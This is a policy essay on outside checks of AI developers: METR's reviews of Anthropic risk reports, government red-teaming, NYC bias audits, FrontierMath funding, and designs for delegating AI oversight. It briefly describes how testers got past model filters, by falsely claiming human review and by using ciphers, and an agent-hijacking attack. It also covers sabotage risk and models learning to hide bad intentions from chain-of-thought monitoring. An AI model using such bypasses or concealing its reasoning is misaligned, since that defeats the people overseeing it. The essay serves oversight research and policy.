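In 1894, fire insurers in Chicago helped an engineer, William Merrill, set up the laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories (UL). Electric lighting was new, and insurers had to pay when bad wiring burned down a building, so they wanted strict tests. UL wrote safety standards, tested products against them and let manufacturers put its mark on those that passed.

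Manufacturers now pay for the tests, which creates a conflict of interest. UL has some protection against this because other laboratories can repeat most of its tests, and a certified lamp that catches fire can embarrass it publicly. Its staff also visit factories unannounced to check that the products being made still match the sample that passed. Nobody knows how many fires UL's testing and inspections have prevented, because building codes, circuit breakers and better materials spread during the same decades.

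A mark can still mislead buyers if it covers only part of a product. In 2015, hoverboards (self-balancing electric scooters) began to catch fire. Some had chargers or other components with a UL mark, but UL had not certified any complete hoverboard. Early in 2016, UL published requirements for the whole electrical system, and within weeks the US Consumer Product Safety Commission told manufacturers and sellers to meet them.

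UL could move that fast because engineers already understood how batteries fail. A laboratory can overcharge a battery until it burns and then set a limit below that point. Larkmoor's evaluators have no comparable way to find the point at which a model could escape its developer's control, so a quick standard for that danger would involve much more guesswork.

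## How have outside checks on AI performed so far?

Outside checks on AI have a much shorter record than product testing. Most of that record covers whether a check took place and what it found, with little evidence on whether companies changed what they were doing afterward. The clearest changes came when developers fixed security flaws that government testers had found. New York City's law on hiring tools has produced few public audits. METR's reviews led Anthropic to correct a report, but there is no public sign that the reviews delayed a release.

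| Check | Did it take place? | What did it find? | What did the company change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's bias audits | 18 of 391 employers had posted one by late 2023 | Nine of 386 published ratios fell below the usual warning line | One employer avoided using such tools for New York jobs |
| METR's 2025 review of Anthropic | Yes, over about ten weeks | A wrong answer about how Anthropic had trained a model | Anthropic revised its report |
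| METR's November 2026 work at Anthropic | Yes, over 11 weeks | Anthropic's August report had understated how much AI was speeding up its research | Anthropic said five days later that it had met its own warning threshold, though METR's influence is unclear |
| US government test of ChatGPT Agent, 2025 | Yes | Two security flaws | OpenAI fixed them within one business day |
| US and UK government tests of Anthropic's filters | Yes | Several ways around the filters | Anthropic redesigned part of its safeguards |

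### New York City's bias audits

Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023 and was the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial AI systems. An employer that uses certain software to screen applicants must hire an independent auditor every year, post the results on its website and tell applicants about the software. The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two:

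impact ratio = the group's selection rate / the most successful group's selection rate

Larkmoor's hiring tool would have an impact ratio of 0.6 for women, below the 0.8 threshold in the federal four-fifths rule. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish the 0.6 result and keep using the tool.

The city's rules also leave much of the audit undefined. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, auditors must work out for themselves how to get access to the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. The rules don't specify whether the audit covers the software alone or the whole hiring decision. Most employers rent their software from a vendor, so neither they nor their auditors can usually see its training data or inner workings.

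Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, tested whether a job seeker could find the required documents. In October and November 2023, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to applicants from 13. Of the 267 employers then advertising jobs in New York, 14 had posted an audit. The sample came mainly from employers that hire Cornell University graduates, so results may differ for shops and warehouses. But *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites a companion study with a similarly low total of 19 published audits in the law's first six months.

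The other 373 employers didn't necessarily break the law, which covers software only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Employers decide for themselves whether they meet any of these conditions, and applicants can't see how they weight the score. For example, a firm that rents a tool from Larkmoor would need an audit if it gave the tool's score 40% of the weight and the interview and the applicant's experience 30% each. Another firm renting the same tool wouldn't need one if it gave the interview 40% and the score and experience 30% each.

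A missing audit could therefore mean that an employer doesn't use such software, believes the law doesn't apply, is still looking for an auditor or is breaking the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because outsiders can count only the employers that comply. They also wrote to employers, and 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them.

Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8, but auditors interviewed for the companion study said that many tools on the market, and perhaps most, fall below that threshold. Several auditors had clients that paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer took down a report that showed ratios below 0.8 in two categories, although it may have done so because it had stopped using the software in New York.

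Employers have a reason to hide a bad result, because federal regulators or rejected applicants could use it against them in court. The city's fines reach $1,500 a day for each violation, or about $550,000 if one continues for a year, but a discrimination case can cost far more. Suppose 40 employers each audit one tool, and half get a bad result, meaning a ratio below 0.8. If all 20 employers with good results publish them but only two of the 20 with bad results do, bad results make up 9% of the published audits, compared with 50% of all the audits.

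The study documents one employer that changed its behaviour, choosing not to use automated hiring tools for New York jobs while using them elsewhere. That may have protected some New Yorkers from a biased tool, but it did nothing for applicants in other cities. The law was also supposed to help applicants avoid biased employers, but none of the published reports explained the results well enough for an applicant to do that.

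The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law mainly in response to complaints, but applicants can hardly complain if they can't tell whether the law covers an employer. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called this enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's staff examined 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, whereas the department had found one. After this check on its work, the department agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

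Illinois's law on frontier developers avoids part of this problem because it defines coverage by computing power and revenue. Outsiders can estimate both, so it would be hard for a developer to quietly claim that the law didn't apply.

### METR's first reviews of Anthropic

METR's reviews of Anthropic are more like peer review than like New York's bias audits. Anthropic writes a risk report arguing that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and METR examines the argument and some of the private evidence behind it.

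METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) assessed Anthropic's argument that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4 or 4.1 sabotaging people's work in ways that could lead to a catastrophe, for example by tampering with the training data of a later model. Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report, a draft critique by one of Anthropic's own teams, sample data from its alignment tests and internal evidence about the models' ability to act on their own. METR sent Anthropic a list of assumptions to confirm or deny.

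Anthropic revised parts of its risk report after METR asked for details about one of its answers. The report relied partly on the models' chains of thought, which are less trustworthy if training has penalised a model for expressing bad intentions, because the model may learn to hide such intentions instead of losing them. Anthropic first told METR that training had included a negligible amount of this pressure. After METR's request, it investigated further and found evidence that the amount might not have been negligible.

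This check found something and led to a correction, but to a document about models already on sale. A change in how Anthropic trains its models would matter more, and METR wrote that the company had suggested steps toward this.

METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low, but thought Anthropic was too confident that its tests would reveal hidden bad goals. Anthropic dealt with many of METR's criticisms before publication. An earlier draft of METR's review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones, and the final version listed three significant and nine minor ones, some of them new. Anthropic's redactions were small and clearly marked, and METR considered them justified.

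METR's ability to check Anthropic's answers was limited. It wanted to interview employees who hadn't seen those answers, to find out whether their accounts matched, but it had interviewed only one by the time it published. It also couldn't verify Anthropic's estimates of how much computing power separated one model from the next. These gaps matter less if the company is honest, but a company that wanted to mislead METR could have exploited them.

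METR was more critical in May 2026, when it reviewed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research (METR, 2026). It found that the company's evidence did not adequately support this conclusion. The argument relied partly on a survey of employees who used the model. METR objected to the survey's small sample and the way it framed its questions, and noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed with the conclusion, because its own tests and other evidence published since the model's release supported it.

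Catching a bad argument for a true conclusion is useful because the company may use the same argument for a later model that is dangerous. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report, but it could not check everything the report relied on. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) notes that much of the evidence was private and that METR had seen only some of it, partly through other projects.

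### Did Anthropic understate its acceleration?

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. The company reaches it if its models are improving, or are expected to improve, at twice the fastest rate they sustained before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause of the increase (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). The difference between a speedup of just under twofold and one of twofold can therefore decide whether the company has reached the threshold.

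In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR also read a private version, which was less definite. In that version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and thought it was more likely too high than too low, but also wrote that a figure above two was plausible. METR calculated from numbers in the private version that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

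The public sentence was technically consistent with that indicator, since 1.97 is less than two, but it was misleading because readers would not have guessed how close the company was to the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

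METR published that review on 5 November, together with the results of a longer investigation at Anthropic. METR's staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October, doing the work of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews with employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR accepted no payment but used free access to Anthropic's models, mostly to analyse data.

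METR made several estimates of how much faster Anthropic's models were improving than they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of the estimates use Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests.

| Basis of the estimate | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not have been a surprise |
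| Anthropic's index, main analysis | 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Anthropic's index, other reasonable assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included in the analysis | 1.4 times |

The last two rows leave considerable doubt about whether Anthropic has doubled its pace. METR's overall judgement also depended on other evidence, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the project, points out that the redactions include METR's reasons for thinking AI is the main cause of the faster pace. They also include its analysis of bottlenecks that might slow progress, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

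Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That concern is reasonable, since describing how to speed up AI research could help rivals do the same, but it is also convenient for a company that wants to keep its lead. In 2025 METR judged Anthropic's redactions justified, but this time it reported the company's reason without endorsing it, as Brinsa notes. METR was able to list important evidence that it couldn't discuss, and warned that readers would have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

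Anthropic did change its public position. In the same week as METR's report, it said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it said in an amended filing that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones.

METR may have influenced both statements, because Anthropic had to read the report before redacting it. But the company also had its own data and a legal duty not to mislead investors, so outsiders can't tell how much difference METR made. The filings changed only what Anthropic disclosed, and are not evidence that it trained or released its models differently.

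### Can an evaluator criticise a developer and keep its access?

METR has not so far lost access for criticising Anthropic. Five months after METR found Anthropic's evidence inadequate, the company let METR staff work inside its offices. This is encouraging, but Anthropic is only one developer, and it volunteered for scrutiny. METR also agreed each time that the models posed little risk of catastrophe. A harder test would be a finding that a profitable new model was too dangerous to release.

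The terms of METR's reviews of Anthropic have varied. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic had the right to veto their October review or redact any part of it. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. An unused veto can still influence a review, because the reviewers know about it when they write. For the November investigation, Anthropic could refuse individual requests for information and redact anything that wasn't public, but METR could disclose that redactions existed and whether they affected its findings. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic also kept the power to require some redactions under the new office arrangement. Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*, compares METR's access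 under that arrangement to an employee's.

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues described AAL-1, the lowest of their four assurance levels, as the peak of current practice. METR probably went further in the autumn, though only on acceleration, because it saw internal training data and interviewed the staff who could explain it. However, the public can't check METR's reasoning, and a second evaluator trying to repeat the analysis from the published version would lack most of the important evidence. The obvious remedy is to let another independent body read the full report in confidence. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress ask to see it.

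Voluntary access also lets companies avoid comparison. If Larkmoor had refused to admit METR, nobody could have reported that Larkmoor understated its own acceleration. A developer that opens its records can look worse than a rival that keeps them closed, which gives other developers a reason to refuse access. Compulsory audits that covered the same questions at every company would remove that reason.

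### What have government testers changed?

The best-documented changes to AI products came from tests by the UK AI Security Institute and its US counterpart, CAISI. OpenAI and Anthropic each published an account of this work in September 2025.

CAISI examined ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can use websites on a person's behalf. It found two new security flaws and combined them with a technique for hijacking AI agents. The attack worked about half the time. It would have let an attacker control the computer systems the agent could reach during a session and impersonate the user on websites they had logged into. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day. CAISI had received early access to the product but found the flaws in the released version, so customers were briefly exposed.

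The UK institute tested the safeguards meant to stop ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 from helping someone make a biological weapon. It sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses. OpenAI responded to some with engineering fixes, changes to its policy enforcement and further training of its filters.

Anthropic let both institutes attack several versions of the filters that protect its models. The institutes could get past an early version by falsely claiming that a human had already reviewed the request, and they could disguise harmful requests with ciphers. One method worked on so many kinds of request that Anthropic redesigned the underlying safeguards instead of just blocking that method. This is probably the clearest public example of an outside test that changed how a developer protects its models.

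These accounts come from the developers, however, and a company is more likely to publicise a flaw it fixed than one it left alone. Neither account describes a case in which the testers wanted a change and the company refused. In an earlier joint report, published in November 2024, the two governments tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet that Anthropic had released the month before. They found that publicly known jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards, defeated its built-in safeguards in most cases. They did not report what Anthropic did about this.

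Some indirect evidence suggests that safeguards have improved. In December 2025 the UK institute reported that it had found a universal jailbreak, one that works across many harmful requests, in every system it had tested. But finding one took its experts about ten minutes in one model and more than seven hours in another released six months later. The developers also had their own testers and might have made this improvement without the institute.

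The public doesn't know whether testers found anything serious in most government tests, or whether the developer acted on what they found. The two institutes have run dozens of tests, but detailed public accounts of fixes cover only a few products. The institutes could publish how many serious problems they found in each model, how many the developer fixed before release and how long the fixes took, without revealing the attacks that worked. Those numbers would be of little use to an attacker but would show whether the tests were making products safer.

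### Who paid for FrontierMath?

Even a well-designed test can lose credibility if its designers conceal who paid for it. In November 2024, Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, published FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult, previously unpublished mathematics problems. The best models at the time solved less than 2% of them. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved about 25%.

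At about the same time, Epoch added an acknowledgement to its paper disclosing that OpenAI had funded the benchmark. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known. The arrangement attracted wide attention in January 2025, when it also emerged that OpenAI, which had reported its own score on the benchmark, had access to most of the problems and their solutions.

Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, said the group had made a mistake. Its contract had barred it from revealing the partnership until around the launch of o3, and he said it should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. He promised that contributors to future projects would get clearer information about funding and access at the start. He also said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems. That promise is weak protection, because outsiders can't check whether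 OpenAI kept it.

Epoch's other precaution was a holdout set of 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive. If a model did much better on the other problems than on these, Epoch would have reason to suspect that it had trained on the answers. But 50 problems can reveal only a large difference. Because of chance variation, a model that could solve 25% of such problems without having seen the answers would usually get between 7 and 18 of the 50 right, so Epoch could be fairly confident that something was wrong only if the model scored below 7. Epoch had not finished the set when OpenAI announced its 25% result, so nobody had independently confirmed that result.

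In April 2025, Epoch tested the public version of o3, which solved about 10% of the problems. This doesn't prove that the earlier score was dishonest, because Epoch used a newer set of problems and the released model wasn't the version OpenAI had tested in December. OpenAI may also have let the model use more computing power or given it better tools. But a customer who had relied on the December announcement would have expected the released model to be much better at math than it was.

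## How can a government keep control of a task it has handed over?

A government that relies on a private audit, like the customer who relied on OpenAI's December score, has a result but may not know how it was produced. To stay in control, the government needs enough experts of its own to judge the work, legal power to act on the findings, and an official who answers for the outcome. The bills before Congress in December 2026 differ widely in how much of this they would keep within government.

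### What a government can lose

Officials who stop running tests gradually lose the ability to tell a good test from a bad one. Langenbucher notes that several laws relied on credit ratings from private agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Many of those ratings proved badly wrong, and so did the rules that relied on them. The EU has since told its institutions to avoid rules that depend solely or mechanically on ratings. A law that accepted an auditor's certificate as proof that a model was safe would make the same mistake.

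Britain had a similar experience with building safety. The government privatised its building research laboratory in 1997 but kept relying on the laboratory's fire tests and advice. In 2017 a fire at Grenfell Tower in London killed 72 people. A public inquiry into the fire found that much of the laboratory's work on external walls had lacked scientific rigour and effective oversight. Some of that work dated from before the sale, so privatisation was not the only cause. The inquiry's final report in 2024 recommended that ministers appoint a chief construction adviser with a staff and a budget, which would give them expert advice of their own.

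A government can also lose the ability to act on what it learns. Suppose an audit firm reports that Larkmoor falsified its safety records. To fine Larkmoor, the regulator may have to prove this in court, which will be difficult if the audit firm holds the only copies of the logs and its contract forbids sharing them.

Punishing a bad auditor is hard when few others can do the work. In 2005 the accounting firm KPMG admitted that it had helped wealthy clients evade taxes through fraudulent shelters. Prosecutors let it pay $456 million instead of indicting it, partly because a conviction might have destroyed the firm and left only three large competitors. If only two firms could audit AI developers, both would know that the government could not easily close either of them.

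Finally, delegation can make it unclear who is to blame. After a disaster, Larkmoor could point to its clean audit, the auditor to the standard, and the regulator to the auditor's valid licence. The Grenfell inquiry found that responsibility for building safety was scattered among several departments and public bodies, and recommended a single regulator under one minister.

### Officials must have the last word

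The US Constitution limits how much power a legislature can give to private bodies. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the producers of most of the nation's coal agree with miners' representatives on hours and wages that bound the rest of the industry. The Court objected that the law gave private parties power over their competitors. Congress wrote a new law under which producers could only propose minimum prices, and a government commission approved, rejected or changed them. The Court upheld that arrangement in 1940.

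A more recent case concerned a fund that subsidises phone and internet services. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) relies on a private non-profit company to estimate how much money the fund will need, and uses the estimate to calculate what phone companies must contribute. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld this arrangement by six votes to three, because the company only advises the FCC, which makes the final decisions.

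An AI law can let private firms test models, write reports and recommend that a regulator block a release. It would be much more vulnerable in court if it let those firms ban a model on their own authority or write binding rules that no official could change.

The EU has a similar limit, called the *Meroni* doctrine after a 1958 case. An Italian steel company had challenged charges set by two private bodies that ran a scrap-metal scheme for the European Coal and Steel Community. The Court of Justice ruled that a European institution may delegate clearly defined executive tasks that it can supervise, but not broad discretion over policy. In 2014 the Court allowed the EU's financial markets agency to restrict some risky trades in emergencies, because legislation closely defined that power and courts could review its use. But the agency is a public body, so the ruling offers less support for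 giving discretion to a private one. Under these limits, a government could more easily delegate measuring a hiring tool's error rate than deciding what error rate society should accept.

Legal authority to make the final decision does not guarantee that an official can use it well. Under the FCC's rules, the company's estimates take effect if the Commission does nothing for 14 days. An AI regulator that employed no model testers could satisfy the courts and still approve everything its auditors recommended.

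### Five designs and their weak points

| Design | Failure it helps prevent | Failure it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A public supervisor inspects the auditors | Careless or dishonest audits | Politicians weaken the supervisor, or the criteria are too loose |
| Licensed private regulators compete | Rules that are slow and out of date | Developers choose lenient regulators |
| A certificate reduces the developer's liability | Developers refuse voluntary checks | Developers choose lenient certifiers, and victims lose compensation |
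| Insurers check their customers | The checker loses nothing when it is wrong | Nobody pays for harm above the policy limit |
| Government evaluators work inside companies | Officials lose their expertise and depend on others' reports | Evaluators are too few, or grow too close to the company |

Brundage and colleagues want policymakers to create an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB, the US board that inspects financial auditors. It would be a non-profit so that it could adapt as fast as private industry. The government would have final approval of its standards, in line with Supreme Court rulings, and the body could revoke a bad auditor's accreditation. They also suggest that charities, investors and insurers pay for published checks on audits, which could start without a new law.

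The PCAOB's inspections seem to have improved audits. Inspectors who read the audit files on several AI developers would also learn what good work looks like. But a careful audit of a weak safety framework could still pass inspection.

The most serious legal challenge to the PCAOB came from the Free Enterprise Fund, a free-market advocacy group, and an accounting firm that the board had criticised. They argued that the board had government powers but was too far removed from anyone accountable to voters. In 2010 the Supreme Court partly agreed, and made it easier for the SEC, which oversees the board, to dismiss its members. The SEC has since replaced nearly all of them. A supervisor of AI auditors would face the same dilemma, because officials who can easily dismiss its members can also pressure them to be lenient, while members who can't be dismissed aren't accountable for their mistakes.

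### Would competing regulators race to the bottom?

In 2023, Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed a more radical form of delegation called regulatory markets. A government sets the outcomes it wants, such as a maximum accident rate, and licenses private regulators to achieve them. Every developer must hire one of these regulators but can choose which. The private regulator sets the detailed rules and monitors its clients. The government checks the results and can suspend or withdraw the regulator's licence.

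Competition between regulators would encourage better methods of regulation. If one regulator demands weekly paperwork and another builds software that finds dangerous requests automatically, developers will prefer the second as long as it is cheaper and meets the government's target. Legislators would not have to know in advance which method was better.

However, a developer can also save money by choosing a regulator that overlooks problems. Hadfield and Clark rely on the threat of losing a licence to prevent this, and the threat works only if the government can tell which regulators are lenient.

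When harms are frequent, a government can tell a strict regulator from a lenient one by their results. Suppose the strict regulator's clients leak customer data 100 times a year, while similar clients of the lenient one do so 200 times. Officials would notice within a year. But suppose the harm is a catastrophe, and leniency raises its yearly risk among a regulator's clients from 1% to 2%. The strict regulator then has a 95% chance of going five years without a catastrophe, and the lenient one has a 90% chance. The government would probably learn which regulator was lenient only after the disaster it wanted to prevent.

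The government could instead measure something that happens more often, such as the share of surprise attacks that a developer's safeguards stop. But it would then need its own testers to run the attacks or check the results. A regulatory market can reduce the number of officials needed to write rules, but the government still needs officials who can test models.

Frank Partnoy, a legal scholar whose work Langenbucher cites, argued that when the law requires a credit rating, the rating agency is selling a "regulatory licence", which is valuable to the buyer even if the rating is inaccurate. This criticism applies strongly to private regulators, because a developer that must have one would pay even for a bad one.

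The Washington Examiner opinion article *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* favours private verification but accepts part of this objection. It supports voluntary markets for everyday risks, such as unreliable business software or chatbots that might steer a teenager towards self-harm, but considers catastrophic risks too serious for voluntary checks. This division is sensible, though compulsory checks can also be lenient.

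### What does a liability shield do to the choice of checker?

Under early drafts of California's SB 813, developers could have volunteered for certification by a state-approved private body. As an incentive, a certificate would have made it harder to sue them for injuries or property damage. The enacted law dropped this protection.

A shield can make it more profitable to shop for a lenient certifier. Suppose Larkmoor has a 1% chance each year of causing a $1 billion accident, and could afford to pay the damages. A strict certifier requires $6 million of safety work, which reduces the chance to 0.2%. A lenient certifier requires $1 million of paperwork, which doesn't change the risk. The table shows the cost of the work plus the average damages Larkmoor would pay.

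| Share of damages that Larkmoor pays | Cost with strict certifier | Cost with lenient certifier | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | $8 million | $11 million | Strict |
| Half | $7 million | $6 million | Lenient |
| None | $6 million | $1 million | Lenient |

If r is the share of damages that Larkmoor still pays, it prefers the strict certifier when:

6 + 2r < 1 + 10r

So r must be above 62.5%. Below that, Larkmoor saves money by choosing the lenient certifier, and the average harm to other people is $10 million a year instead of $2 million.

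A shield from lawsuits makes more sense if only strict certificates qualify for it, but then someone has to inspect the certifiers and reject the lenient ones. It also makes more sense for small developers that could not pay for a disaster, since the threat of a lawsuit gives them less reason to be careful. Brundage and colleagues oppose a broad shield in return for a shallow audit, and they have the stronger argument for the largest developers, which can pay a good deal of compensation.

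Legislators can weaken incentives further by shielding verifiers from liability. A June 2026 draft of the federal bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan included such a shield for independent verification organisations (IVOs), according to IAPP's *A view from DC*. The official summary of the July version mentions a ban on material misrepresentations by IVOs but no liability shield.

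### Can insurers do the checking?

An insurer that approves a dangerous customer may have to pay for the damage, so it has a better reason than most auditors to find problems. Hartford Steam Boiler, founded in 1866, sent engineers to inspect the boilers it insured. Boiler explosions were common then, so the company could often compare its inspectors' judgments with actual accidents.

AI insurers have much less experience to learn from, and some have asked regulators to let them exclude AI risks from their policies. Brundage and colleagues want governments to approve or reject these requests quickly. They also want governments that buy AI to require frontier developers to have explicit cover for AI risks. Two people from an AI insurance company helped write the paper, but the proposal is reasonable because an insurer that doesn't know whether its policy covers a risk has little reason to investigate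 it.

Developers can still shop for an insurer that asks few questions. The insurer then bears the cost of its leniency, but only up to the policy limit.

In 2022, the legal scholars Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz objected more broadly that insurers often have little reason to make their customers safer, because they can raise prices or exclude a risk instead. Competitors may also copy the precautions that an insurer has paid to research. Another disadvantage for governments is that insurers normally keep their findings to themselves, so a law that relied on insurers should require them to share serious findings with the regulator.

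### Three federal bills

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main proposals in Congress. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, and none had passed by early December.

| | SAFE AI Act | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act |
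|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Representatives Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy | Representative Trahan | Senator Schiff |
| Who evaluates the models | Government staff inside the companies | Private IVOs | Private IVOs |
| When a developer may release a model | If it meets government standards and the government does not block it | Unless the government blocks it | After the government approves it |

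**SAFE AI** is the only one of the three with sponsors from both parties. Government evaluators would test models both before a company used them internally and before release. According to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the draft would create civil penalties and emergency powers to stop models that pose an immediate danger. Hashim and colleagues report that it would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. The government's testing centre, CAISI, could limit how fast a company's models gain new capabilities and require meaningful human oversight of the company's research.

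Of the three, this bill would do the most to preserve public expertise. Evaluators who work with models every day can judge a developer's claims without waiting for a private report, and Larkmoor couldn't choose its evaluators. But the government would have to recruit them. Ten evaluators at each of six companies would be 60 people, slightly more than CAISI's whole $11 million budget could pay for.

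Embedded officials can also become too sympathetic to the company. In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, to review its supervision of banks. Beim found that examiners were too deferential to the banks, and one person he interviewed had seen this begin within three weeks. Rotating evaluators between companies would help, although each new team would need time to learn how its company works.

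The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that backs the FRONTIER Act, makes the strongest argument against relying on government evaluators, which is that licensed private specialists offer expertise, greater capacity and an incentive to compete. Hashim and colleagues prefer the SAFE AI Act but criticise its timetable, because most of its measures would start only 18 months after it passed, or in December 2028 if Congress passed it in June 2027.

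Government testers can work outside the companies. A 2025 bill would have created a testing programme at the Energy Department, with fines of at least $1 million a day for developers that refused to take part, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The department would also have arranged independent assessments where feasible, which would have given officials a second opinion on their own tests.

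**FRONTIER.** The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes two layers of private checks in the July version of this bill. Every large developer would have to hire an auditor each year to check whether it followed its own safety framework. Developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of spending on AI development would also need a licensed IVO to judge whether the framework was good enough. The IVO's review addresses a serious weakness of the Illinois law, under which a company can pass an audit by following a weak framework.

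The July bill defined adequate safeguards as those that ensure a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Under that definition, a private firm retained by the developer would help decide how much catastrophic risk the benefits justify. The *Washington Examiner* article describes a version in which CAISI and other federal bodies would define acceptable risk, which is a better way to divide the work.

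The bill handles emergencies well because private IVOs would report the risk, but the Secretary of Commerce would decide what to do and answer for the decision. An IVO that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary, who could then suspend or restrict the model. A provisional order would expire after 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary would need a new finding to renew it. The developer could demand a hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order.

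That official would need staff who could judge the alarm in time. The June draft authorised $100 million a year for CAISI, which would have licensed the IVOs, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *GAAIA discussion draft section by section*. The July bill gave that licensing job to a new Under Secretary of Commerce, and its summary mentions no budget. A critique on the forum LessWrong is titled *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*.

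OpenAI supports the bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Many safety and consumer groups want more. In a September letter to Senate leaders, ARI (2026) and more than a dozen other organisations insisted that the government, not AI companies, set binding safety standards. The revised FRONTIER Act still has no binding federal standards, but it no longer includes the July version's ban on new state rules about transparency, audits and incident reports for frontier AI.

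According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, which would let developers pay evaluators registered with the Commerce Department as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that this could make it legally harder than it is now to stop a dangerous release. A high threshold protects developers from arbitrary orders, but it also limits how the government can respond to a worrying report that doesn't prove imminent danger.

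Senator Adam Schiff announced the **MONITOR** bill on 3 December, Targeted News Service reports. It would require approval before release, which would prevent Larkmoor from launching a model while officials were still reading a bad test result. Schiff had earlier praised the idea of independent monitors inside AI companies in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026).

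The approval is only as reliable as the evidence behind it, which would come from private verifiers. An official who can refuse a licence can also use that power to favour friendly companies. This is already a concern, because the Center for American Progress, a think tank, argues that the Trump administration's supposedly voluntary reviews amount to licensing in practice. Officials would be easier to hold to account under a licensing law with published criteria and a right of appeal than under an informal system with the same effect.

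### Controls that any design can include

The most direct way to keep developers from shopping for a lenient checker is for the government to assign one. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary could assign each developer a licensed IVO. Assigning each developer a single regulator would defeat the purpose of a regulatory market, but a government could offer a developer two or three regulators chosen at random and forbid it to switch for several years. Standard contract terms, which Brundage and colleagues also recommend, offer weaker protection.

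Back-checks, which repeat some of an auditor's tests, reduced false reports in Gujarat as part of a wider reform. If the government's own staff repeat a tenth of the tests at every company, they also get regular practice, find out which auditors are careless, and could take over some of the work if an audit firm failed.

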